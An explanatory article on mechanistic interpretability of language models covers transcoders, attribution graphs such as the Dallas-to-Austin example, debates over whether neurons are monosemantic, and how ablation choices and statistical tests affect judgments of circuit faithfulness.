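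$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i ,$$

so the autoencoder has to rebuild each vector from a few features. If superposition is the problem, each feature should recover one of the overlapping directions. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label such as "Texas".

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model but not the computation between two points. To find out how a feature before an MLP block affects a feature after it, researchers still have to trace the effect through the block's neurons. A transcoder avoids this by predicting the block's output from its input, so the transcoder's features can replace the block's neurons in the analysis. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

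| | Reads | Learns to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one point | The same activations |
| Transcoder | The input to an MLP block | The output of that block |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The input to an MLP block | The outputs of that block and all later ones |

Suppose six successive MLP blocks each strengthen the same information about Texas. A set of ordinary transcoders might need six "Texas" features, one per layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one feature that writes to all six layers. This shortens the paths in the graph, but the transcoder is large. A cross-layer transcoder for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, with 49,152 features per layer, has about 2.9 billion weights in its decoders alone, more than 20 times the total in GPT-2 small.

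Low error doesn't show that the features are meaningful. A sparse autoencoder trained on a transformer with random weights can also score well on the usual overall measures, so researchers have to check features individually before treating them as something the model learned.

### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to later features and to the logits.

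Researchers first replace all the MLP blocks with the transcoder. Its errors accumulate from layer to layer and can change the model's predictions, so researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt, which adds back what the transcoder misses at every layer and position. If a block's output is (1.0, 2.0) and the transcoder predicts (0.9, 1.7), an error node supplies the remaining (0.1, 0.3). The local replacement model then gives exactly the same logits as the original model on that prompt.

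Ameisen and colleagues also freeze every attention weight and every normalisation factor at its value in the original run. With these fixed, everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear. For a source feature $s$ and a later target feature $t$ at the same position, the direct edge has the weight

$$w_{s \to t} = a_s \,(d_s \cdot e_t),$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ is the total of what it writes to the layers before $t$, and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. A feature with an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.4 adds 0.8 to the input of $t$. If a head carries the information between positions with an attention weight of 0.5, and its value and output matrices leave it unchanged, the contribution is 0.4. The incoming edges of a feature, including those from embeddings and error nodes, add up to its input apart from a constant.

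Such a graph has far too many nodes to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to sum to one. To calculate a node's influence, they multiply these shares along each path from the node to the output and add the results. If feature P has a 0.75 share of the input to a logit and feature R has a 0.5 share of the input to P, R has an influence of 0.375 through P. They keep the nodes with the most influence, by default enough to cover 80% of the total, and prune the edges in a similar way.

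Finally, they group similar features by hand into "supernodes" and test the resulting graph on the original model. They suppress or strengthen a group of features and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts. This test is necessary because the transcoder might produce the right activations through different computations from the model's.

### From Dallas to Austin

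*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have learned a single association between Dallas and Austin, or it could have found the state first and then the capital.

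The graph contains the two-step route:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that favour the name of a capital city as the next word.
3. The Texas features and the capital-city features together raise the logit of "Austin", partly by activating features that favour that particular word.

A shortcut also runs from Dallas to the features for saying "Austin", so the direct route and the two-step route both contribute to the answer. This leaves open whether the model depends on the intermediate step.

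To test this, the researchers ran the model on a similar prompt about Oakland, a city in California, and recorded the California features. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and added the California ones. The model's answer changed to "Sacramento", the capital of California. The Dallas prompt doesn't mention California, so the later stage must have used the state supplied by the researchers to choose a capital. Similar swaps gave "Atlanta" for Georgia and "Beijing" for China, although replacements that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

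They also suppressed the groups one at a time. The model gave the capitals of other states without the Dallas features, and words that were not capitals without the features for saying a capital. These results fit the roles in the graph, and the swap in particular is hard to explain if the model uses only a direct association.

The same method can reveal steps that do not follow the order of the text. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes Claude having to write a second line that rhymed with "grab it". Features for the word "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second.

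The graph does not meet all the conditions for a complete pathway. It shows that a head moved information from "Dallas" to a later position, but because the attention weights are frozen, it leaves out the queries and keys that made the head attend to "Dallas". Error nodes have edges going out but none coming in, so a path traced back to one stops there without an explanation. Pruning and grouping remove more detail. The graph also covers only one prompt.

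Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are the successes, and even these explain only a small part of what the model does.

### A test on a known mechanism

Researchers can check attribution graphs against an earlier explanation of the greater-than task. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small using 100 million tokens of web text. The transcoder had 589,824 features, of which 79 were active on average. Its token accuracy, which is probably how often the full replacement model and the original had the same top prediction, was 59%.

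They built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Most of the important features started at the token "11" and led to the last position, as expected. From the edges to the ten highest logits they took the 16 strongest features for each, 160 in total before removing duplicates. They then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and computed each feature's effect on every possible answer. If $a_f$ is the feature's activation, $d_{f,i}$ is what it writes to layer $i$, and $u_y$ is the unembedding row for year $y$, the effect is

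$$a_f \sum_{i \ge \ell} d_{f,i} \cdot u_y .$$

This is direct logit attribution, with the feature's outputs to all layers from its own layer $\ell$ onwards added together.

The strongest feature for the answer "18" was in layer 8. It was most active on text with later years in a series of dates, including one in Roman numerals. When the war began in 1711, the feature raised the logits of years above 12, but this effect hardly changed with the starting year. It raised the logit of "62" even when the war began in 1790. The feature therefore favours large numbers without comparing them to the starting year, although it looks like a greater-than mechanism in the 1711 example. By contrast, the neurons that Hanna, Liu and Variengien found did respond to the starting year.

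Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. It raised the logits of years from about 10 to 30 and lowered those of later years. Goodfire's researchers suggest that GPT-2 small could cover the whole range by combining many narrow features like this, each for a different range of starting years. They selected features from only one prompt, so they could not see the rest of such a set. They also found features that distinguish odd from even numbers, which the earlier account did not include.

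The replication recovered features clearly relevant to the task, but not the same mechanism. Goodfire's researchers point out that their analysis measures each feature alone, while the model uses many together. The transcoder may also divide the computation differently from the neurons. In that case, the graph would describe a real effect on the logits but not the steps by which GPT-2 small produces it.

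### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Training a transcoder would be unnecessary if neurons gave circuits that were just as small. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that earlier comparisons, which suggested that neurons gave larger circuits, used the wrong numbers. Researchers had usually taken the MLP block's output after its second matrix, where each number mixes the activations of all the neurons. The paper uses the neurons' activations before that matrix. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors using individual neurons for particular purposes.

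The test used Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of subject-verb agreement:

| Prompt | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

For each kind, the researchers used 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts to choose the neurons and 40 other pairs to test them. They mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, and then only the circuit. With a perfect circuit, all of the model's logit difference would remain in the first test and none in the second.

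Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. When the researchers ranked the parts with integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. This difference disappeared when the researchers switched to RelP, which also needed one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were then enough for near-perfect results on both tests.

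Like an attribution graph, RelP fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on the prompt. The researchers used the resulting simplified model only to score the neurons, and ran the original model for the final test. There are no error nodes because the neurons are the model's own parts.

This evidence is more about the size of the circuits than about how easy they are to interpret. A circuit of 200 neurons could still be very hard to interpret if each neuron had several unrelated roles. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, with the attention heads running as usual, so they do not show how information about the subject reaches the verb. Circuits of neurons can be specific to their task but inconsistent from one example to the next.

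The paper offers some evidence that the neurons have readable roles. It repeats the city, state and capital example in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and finds small sets of neurons for separate steps, such as getting from a city to its state. Changing these neurons changes the answer. This suggests that the step of identifying the state in the Dallas example doesn't appear only after training a transcoder, although the two studies used different models.

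Models trained with mostly zero weights also have readable neurons, but the neurons in Llama come from ordinary training.

### Do most neurons have one main job?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. He had helped write the 2020 article that made the cat-and-car neuron well known. He now thinks it detects a V shape shared by a cat's face and the front of a car. It also responds to the corner of a pool table, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision of the essay clarifies that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

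Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem polysemantic developed through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first learns one pattern and then extends it to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Under superposition, the combinations would be arbitrary, because the network would put features together only to avoid collisions.

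His main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. They count poles, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In gated MLP blocks, a neuron adds its output vector to the stream when its activation is positive and subtracts it when negative, and the activation can be strong in either direction. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron could therefore have a different job for each sign and still be counted as two poles with one job each.

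The figures also depend on how many weak activations the auditor includes and how broad a job can be. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor could count this as one job or several. Cammarata says the percentages are only a rough guide.

Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he has now used modern AI tools to examine 500 randomly chosen neurons from that model, and thinks about 70% have one main meaning. Both figures are for the same model, unlike those in the jump from 1.7% to 90% that many readers noticed. But the tools and the standard for success both changed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to either one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers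 the work solid but makes the same objection to the larger jump, and notes that interpretability researchers were much less excited than people outside the field.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Cammarata about what counts as a single meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he does not think the essay significantly changes the field's overall picture. He also worries that a description can be right about a neuron's usual role and still miss what the neuron does in combination with another, which matters if the aim is to rule out dangerous behaviour.

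### Testing what neurons do

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to the essay, tests descriptions of neurons more directly. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They traced which earlier parts of the model activate a neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one much more important than the others. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

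AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested whether a judge model could use it to predict the neuron's activity. The judge distinguished passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. However, a description that said only "Colorado" would do well on that test even if the neuron responded to every western state. In a harder test, the judge predicted the neuron's activation at each token, and these predictions replaced the real activations. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron, so the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what those activations do.

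Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it raises the logit of "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron with a confusing set of inputs can therefore have a clear role in a pathway. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

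The number of neurons a model needs is also in dispute. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each forward pass and found that the loss rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three dense families, though only by a factor of 1.4 in Granite.

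The critique also found that the figure for Goodfire's model leaves out the shared expert, a part of the model that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. These results measure how many neurons a model needs, not how many a person can understand, and they come from an online post that has had little outside scrutiny.

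One study needs 200 neurons for a single contrast, such as "is" or "are", with the other neurons held at their averages. Another needs hundreds of thousands for nearly everything the model predicts on ordinary text, with the other neurons set to zero. A task circuit can therefore be small even in a model that uses many neurons on every token.

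## Testing whether a proposed circuit does the work

Two search methods can score about equally well but select different edges for the same task, so researchers also need to test the circuits themselves. In each test, they run some parts of the model normally, ablate the others and measure the output.

### Faithfulness, necessity, completeness and minimality

Normalised faithfulness is the score $f$ that Mueller and colleagues used in their benchmark. With $M(X)$ for the average logit difference when only the parts in $X$ run normally, $N$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for an empty circuit, the score of a circuit $C$ is

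$$f(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(N) - M(\varnothing)} .$$

Suppose the logit difference between "are" and "is" on a set of plural prompts is 4.0 in the full model, 3.4 in the circuit alone, and 1.0 with everything ablated, because the model gives "are" a slightly higher logit whatever the subject. The faithfulness is (3.4 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.80. Some researchers don't subtract the 1.0 baseline. Their ratio would be 3.4 / 4.0 = 0.85, which counts the difference that remains with everything ablated as part of the circuit's contribution. Wang and colleagues used this simpler ratio when they reported 87% for their indirect-object circuit.

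Necessity measures how much of the behaviour disappears when researchers ablate the circuit and keep the rest:

$$\text{necessity}(C) = \frac{M(N) - M(N \setminus C)}{M(N) - M(\varnothing)} .$$

If the logit difference falls from 4.0 to 1.9 without the circuit, the necessity is 2.1 / 3.0 = 0.70.

Wang and colleagues defined completeness by removing the same parts from the circuit and from the full model. A circuit is complete if, for every group $K$ of its parts,

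$$\big| M(C \setminus K) - M(N \setminus K) \big|$$

is small. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the same damage should affect both equally. Their circuit has 26 heads and so about 67 million possible groups, which is why they had to search for bad cases instead of trying them all.

Minimality requires that every part $v$ matters in at least one situation. For each $v$ there must be some group $K$ of other parts in the circuit for which

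$$\big| M(C \setminus K) - M(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) \big|$$

is large. The reason for allowing $K$, instead of just removing $v$ from the intact circuit, is redundancy.

### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose route A normally writes the answer to the residual stream, and route B does so only when A is missing. The logit difference is 4 if at least one route works. Removing either route alone leaves it at 4, because the other still writes the answer. Removing both lowers it to 0.

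| Test | Circuit with A only | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1 | 1 |
| Necessity | 0 | 1 |
| Logit difference after removing A: circuit, full model | 0, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Drop in the circuit when A alone is removed | 4 | 0 |
| Drop in the circuit when A is removed after B | – | 4 |

The circuit with only A is perfectly faithful but incomplete. The necessity score shows this here, because the full model does just as well without A. In the complete circuit, removing one part at a time makes both routes look useless, which is why ACDC drops one of two interchangeable edges. Removing A hurts performance only after B is gone, which is the case that $K$ covers.

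When a component of a language model is disabled, the rest of the model often compensates for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup name movers limit the loss from disabling the regular ones to 5%. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the compensation is about 70%. At that rate, disabling a head that contributes 1.0 to a logit difference would lower the difference by only about 0.3. The final normalisation can add to the repair without any backup component, by enlarging the contributions that remain.

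A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a part is unimportant.

### What replaces the missing activations

All these scores depend on what researchers put in place of the ablated activations. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "are" on every prompt, plus another 1.5 if the subject is plural or minus 1.5 if it is singular. On a plural prompt it contributes 3.5. These are its contributions after three kinds of ablation:

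| Replacement | Contribution | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean over equal numbers of singular and plural prompts | 2 | The general preference for "are" |
| Resampled from a singular prompt | 0.5 | The general preference, and a signal for the wrong verb |

Mean and resampled ablation remove only the part of a component's output that varies across the chosen prompts. Zero ablation also removes the part that stays the same, but it can give later components inputs unlike any they received in training.

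*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in the size of the parts, whether they ablated components or connections, the replacement values, and whether they treated token positions separately. Some ablated the circuit itself, while others ablated everything outside it.

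Miller and his co-authors retested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated whole components. Scores also fell when they ignored the positions that the circuit specifies, and rose when they computed the averages over more sentences. Under some combinations of these choices, prompts scored above 100% or below 0%. They point out that the original researchers would have been less confident in the circuit if they had seen such results, and might have chosen different edges.

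One of their examples shows that the choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. It uses Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the mechanism is known in advance. The program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the position of each token. This edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact because positions are the same in every prompt.

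An earlier comparison tested three search methods based on resampling against a circuit defined by zero ablation, and none recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the standard and made all the methods work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly. Part of the methods' apparent failure came from a mismatch between two definitions of the task.

When the task is to predict an indirect object, Miller and colleagues say researchers should use zero ablation if the circuit is meant to explain why the next word is a name at all, and mean ablation if it is meant to explain only the choice between names.

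### Averages and single prompts

A faithfulness score can be calculated by dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's, or by computing this ratio for each prompt and averaging the results. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. The first method gives 2.25 / 2.5 = 90%. The second gives 112.5%, the average of 75% and 150%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Switching to the second raised their circuit's score substantially.

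The circuit misses by a wide margin on both prompts, in opposite directions, and neither number reflects this. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread across individual prompts with the real circuit too, including a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get that high when the full model barely prefers either name. If its logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the ratio is 20,000%. The extreme values therefore come partly from the formula, but the spread among ordinary prompts is a real weakness of the circuit. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit reproduces the task well on average but not on many single prompts, and they recommend also reporting the worst case.

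### Keeping edges or keeping components

In a component-level test, researchers keep the output of each selected component, and every later component receives it. In an edge-level test, only the later components that the circuit connects to the selected component receive its normal output, and all the others receive the replacement.

Suppose a circuit consists of an edge from head A to head B and another from B to the logits. A component-level test keeps A and B, so its result also includes anything A writes directly to the logits, even though the circuit has no edge from A to the logits.

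Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, worked with InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built to contain known circuits. InterpBench tests these circuits at component level. To get the same outputs from an edge-level test, the researchers had to keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, which expanded one circuit from 30 listed edges to 587. Many of the additional edges may do nothing, but a good component-level score doesn't show that the 30 listed edges are enough.

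The indirect-object circuit has the same mismatch, since Wang and colleagues described it with edges but tested it by ablating components. When Miller and colleagues kept only its edges, at the specified positions, the median score was well above 100%. This means the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does, so the omitted edges must, on balance, reduce the right name's advantage. Miller and colleagues advise testing a circuit as it was described, with the same edges and positions.

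### Statistical tests of published circuits

Later in 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues replaced the usual scores with formal hypothesis tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They tested two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that people had found in trained models: the indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and circuits for induction and for completing Python documentation (the docstring circuit) in much smaller transformers.

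Three of the tests are deliberately strict.

**Equivalence.** If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the full model's score on a random prompt, each should beat the other about equally often:

$$\left| P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < 0.1 .$$

A circuit that beats the model on 45% of prompts is within the limit, but one that beats it on 20% is not. The size of the difference on each prompt doesn't affect the result, so a circuit that is always slightly worse than the model fails, while one that is much better on half the prompts and much worse on the other half passes.

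**Independence.** After researchers remove the circuit, the remaining model's score should be statistically independent of the full model's score. If the remaining model still does better on the prompts where the full model does better, it probably retains some information about the task.

Shi and colleagues' **minimality** test checks whether each edge in a circuit matters by comparing it with useless edges. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the path's new edges and record how much the output changes, then repeat this thousands of times. Removing an edge from the original circuit should have a larger effect than 90% of these random removals.

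| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss violations. The greater-than and indirect-object circuits both failed the minimality test. About half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those of the indirect-object circuit could be removed without making the circuit less faithful. Some of the surplus edges in the indirect-object circuit may belong to backup heads, which would look useless in any test that removes one edge at a time from an otherwise intact circuit. That circuit may therefore fail this version of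 minimality partly because it includes the backup heads that completeness requires.

The published circuits did better on the other two tests, which compare them with random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from outside the circuit. This still held for all but the docstring circuit when the random edges could come from anywhere in the model.

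Shi and colleagues conclude that a necessity score, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, isn't enough to judge the circuit's quality. With resampled ablation, removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit changed the output more than removing the entire model did. Replacing every activation with its value on another prompt gives the model's ordinary output for that prompt, while replacing only some of them mixes the two prompts in a way that never occurs in normal use. The effect disappeared with zero ablation.

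### Looking for the worst prompts

A circuit can score well on average and still fail completely on a small group of prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for such prompts. For each of three tasks, they took 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and ran the circuit on all one million pairs. For each pair, they calculated the KL divergence between the full model's probabilities and the circuit's.

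| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Even on average, the indirect-object circuit matches the model poorly. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives the model's likely tokens about 170 times less probability than the model does, as a geometric average. The circuit can still recover 87% of the logit difference because that measure compares only two names.

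The test is also harsher than the original because the researchers paired clean and corrupted sentences freely. In the usual data for this task, the two sentences differ only in their names, but here the corrupted activations could come from a sentence with a different place and object.

Many of the worst cases for the indirect-object circuit involved a romantic object, "kiss" or "necklace". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The data contained only eight objects, so others might cause failures too. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, which contained a function with a parameter called `file`. The circuit tended to predict `file` although the clean prompt didn't contain it, which means information about parameter names was reaching the output through parts the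 circuit leaves out.

The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely token matched the full model's. It did worst on these cases because the clean prompt had a late year such as 94, which leaves few valid endings, and the corrupted prompt had an early one such as 01, which allows nearly all of them.

These are mistakes that the circuit makes and the full model does not, unlike the errors on long lists that supported Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit.

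A sample can bound how common bad cases are, but it can't reveal the true worst case. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show that with 1,282 independent pairs, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile.

### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

The studies from 2024 showed that a circuit's score changes with the testing method. If every circuit's score rose or fell together when the method changed, researchers could still use the scores to choose between circuits. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues examined whether the ranking of circuits is reliable.

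For each circuit they calculated two numbers on separate sets of 100 prompts. $F$ is the faithfulness, here the KL divergence with a minus sign, so that higher is better. $Q$ is the share of unseen prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. For the greater-than task, $Q$ is instead the share on which the circuit names a later year. Whatever ablation they used for $F$, they always measured $Q$ with resampling. A pair of circuits of equal size is misranked if the better circuit $B$ and the worse circuit $W$ satisfy

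$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B) .$$

The study used fourteen tasks. Ten came from InterpBench, where the true circuit is known. The other four were indirect objects, greater-than, docstrings and acronyms, for which people had found circuits in trained language models.

In the first experiment, which needed no search method, Geng and colleagues took each known or published circuit and replaced between one part and 75% of its parts with parts from outside the circuit. With resampled ablation, faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits in the four language-model tasks. With zero ablation, it misranked 53.4% of the pairs for greater-than, which is worse than chance, and the circuit it ranked higher was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average.

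In one InterpBench task, where the true circuit is known, the altered circuit scored higher than the true one in 71.7% of comparisons using zero ablation, even though in those cases it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often. With resampling, this happened in 1.1% of comparisons, and the differences were tiny.

The second experiment used four discovery methods: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP (a learned edge mask). Each method ran with 30 random seeds per task, for 1,680 runs in total. This table gives the share of misranked pairs in the four language-model tasks, with the average loss in $Q$ in brackets, in percentage points.

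| Method | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

In the InterpBench tasks, the rates with resampling ranged from 2.5% for EAP-IG to 16.2% for Edge-SP. Using the logit difference or probability difference instead of the KL divergence gave similar rates in the language-model tasks, and sometimes all three measures ranked the worse circuit above the better one.

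Many of these errors are small. With 100 test prompts, a loss of one percentage point is a single prompt. $F$ and $Q$ can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the model gives two names probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a divergence of only 0.02 but produces the other answer, while a circuit that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a divergence of 1.2 and produces the same answer. It isn't obvious that the second circuit is the better account of the model. The large losses under zero ablation are much harder to explain this way and are the best evidence in the study.

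$Q$ is also a limited standard, because $Q$ itself depends on resampled ablation and a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. The published docstring circuit matched the model on only 34% of the test prompts, so for that task the study mostly ranks poor circuits against each other.

**Context distortion.** Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to the ablation. The parts that remain in a circuit still read from the residual stream, which ablation changes. One circuit may then score higher than another because it performs better with the replaced signals, not because it is closer to what the model normally does.

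To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the ablated signals to the values they have in the full model on the same prompt. They tried up to 50 combinations of signals per pair on one set of prompts, then checked the successful ones on another set. In 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a combination that made the better circuit rank higher on faithfulness on both sets. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough, often just those entering a single component.

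This shows that the ranking can depend on a few inputs from outside the circuit. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original error, because a search over 50 combinations might also reverse many correct rankings.

Geng and colleagues do not offer a finished remedy. They describe restoration as a diagnostic rather than a better score, because the restored signals may give the circuit information it could not have computed. They suggest that future search methods should represent the outside inputs a circuit depends on and test whether the sources of those inputs belong in the circuit. For now, the results are a reason not to choose between circuits by zero ablation alone or make much of small differences in any faithfulness score.

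### Circuits with proofs

A finite sample of prompts always leaves open what happens on the next one. In February 2026, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, described algorithms that prove a circuit agrees with its model across a continuous range of inputs. Let $f_N(z)$ be the model's output on input $z$, and $f_C(z \mid \alpha)$ the circuit's output when the parts outside it have the activations $\alpha$. Their strongest condition is

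$$\big| f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_N(z) \big| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z \text{ and every } \alpha \in H .$$

$Z$ contains a small region around each of a few chosen inputs, for example every image whose pixels differ from the original by at most 0.01. $H$ contains all the activations that the parts outside the circuit can have on inputs from a similar region. A circuit that satisfies the condition stays within $\delta$ of the model for any replacement values from $H$, so the result does not depend on one particular ablation.

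To check the condition, Hadad and his co-authors join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. They then run a verifier, a program that either proves that no allowed input makes the two outputs differ by more than $\delta$ or fails to do so within a time limit.

**Four grades of minimality.** They also distinguish four meanings of "minimal", and illustrate them with a tiny network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It has six parts with the values

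$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0 .$$

The operation $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1, and 0 otherwise, so combining a value with itself gives 0. The network combines all six parts with $\oplus$, and the result is always $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful if it also gives $x_2$ on every input.

| Grade | What breaks the circuit | Example |
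|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | As above, and no faithful circuit is smaller | $v_1$ |

Removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together from the locally minimal circuit leaves $v_1$, which is faithful alone. Testing one part at a time misses this smaller circuit, because removing any single part makes the circuit unfaithful.

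A simple search that starts with the whole model and discards parts one by one, as ACDC does with edges, can get stuck at a circuit that would stay faithful without some group of parts but not without any single part. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the faithfulness criterion is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If removing a group left a faithful circuit, removing just one member of the group would too, and the search would already have discarded that part.

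Ordinary criteria are not monotonic, so adding parts to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. In the small network, $v_1$ is faithful but $v_1$ and $v_2$ together are not. Shi and colleagues found that the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit went up and down as they removed edges, which they link to heads that lower the logit of the right name. The condition over $Z$ and $H$ is monotonic if $H$ covers all the inputs in $Z$ and any activations that can occur separately can also occur together. The circuit then already has to work for every value an outside part can take, so moving that part inside only reduces the number of cases. The second requirement is strong, since in a real network the activity of one part often limits that of another.

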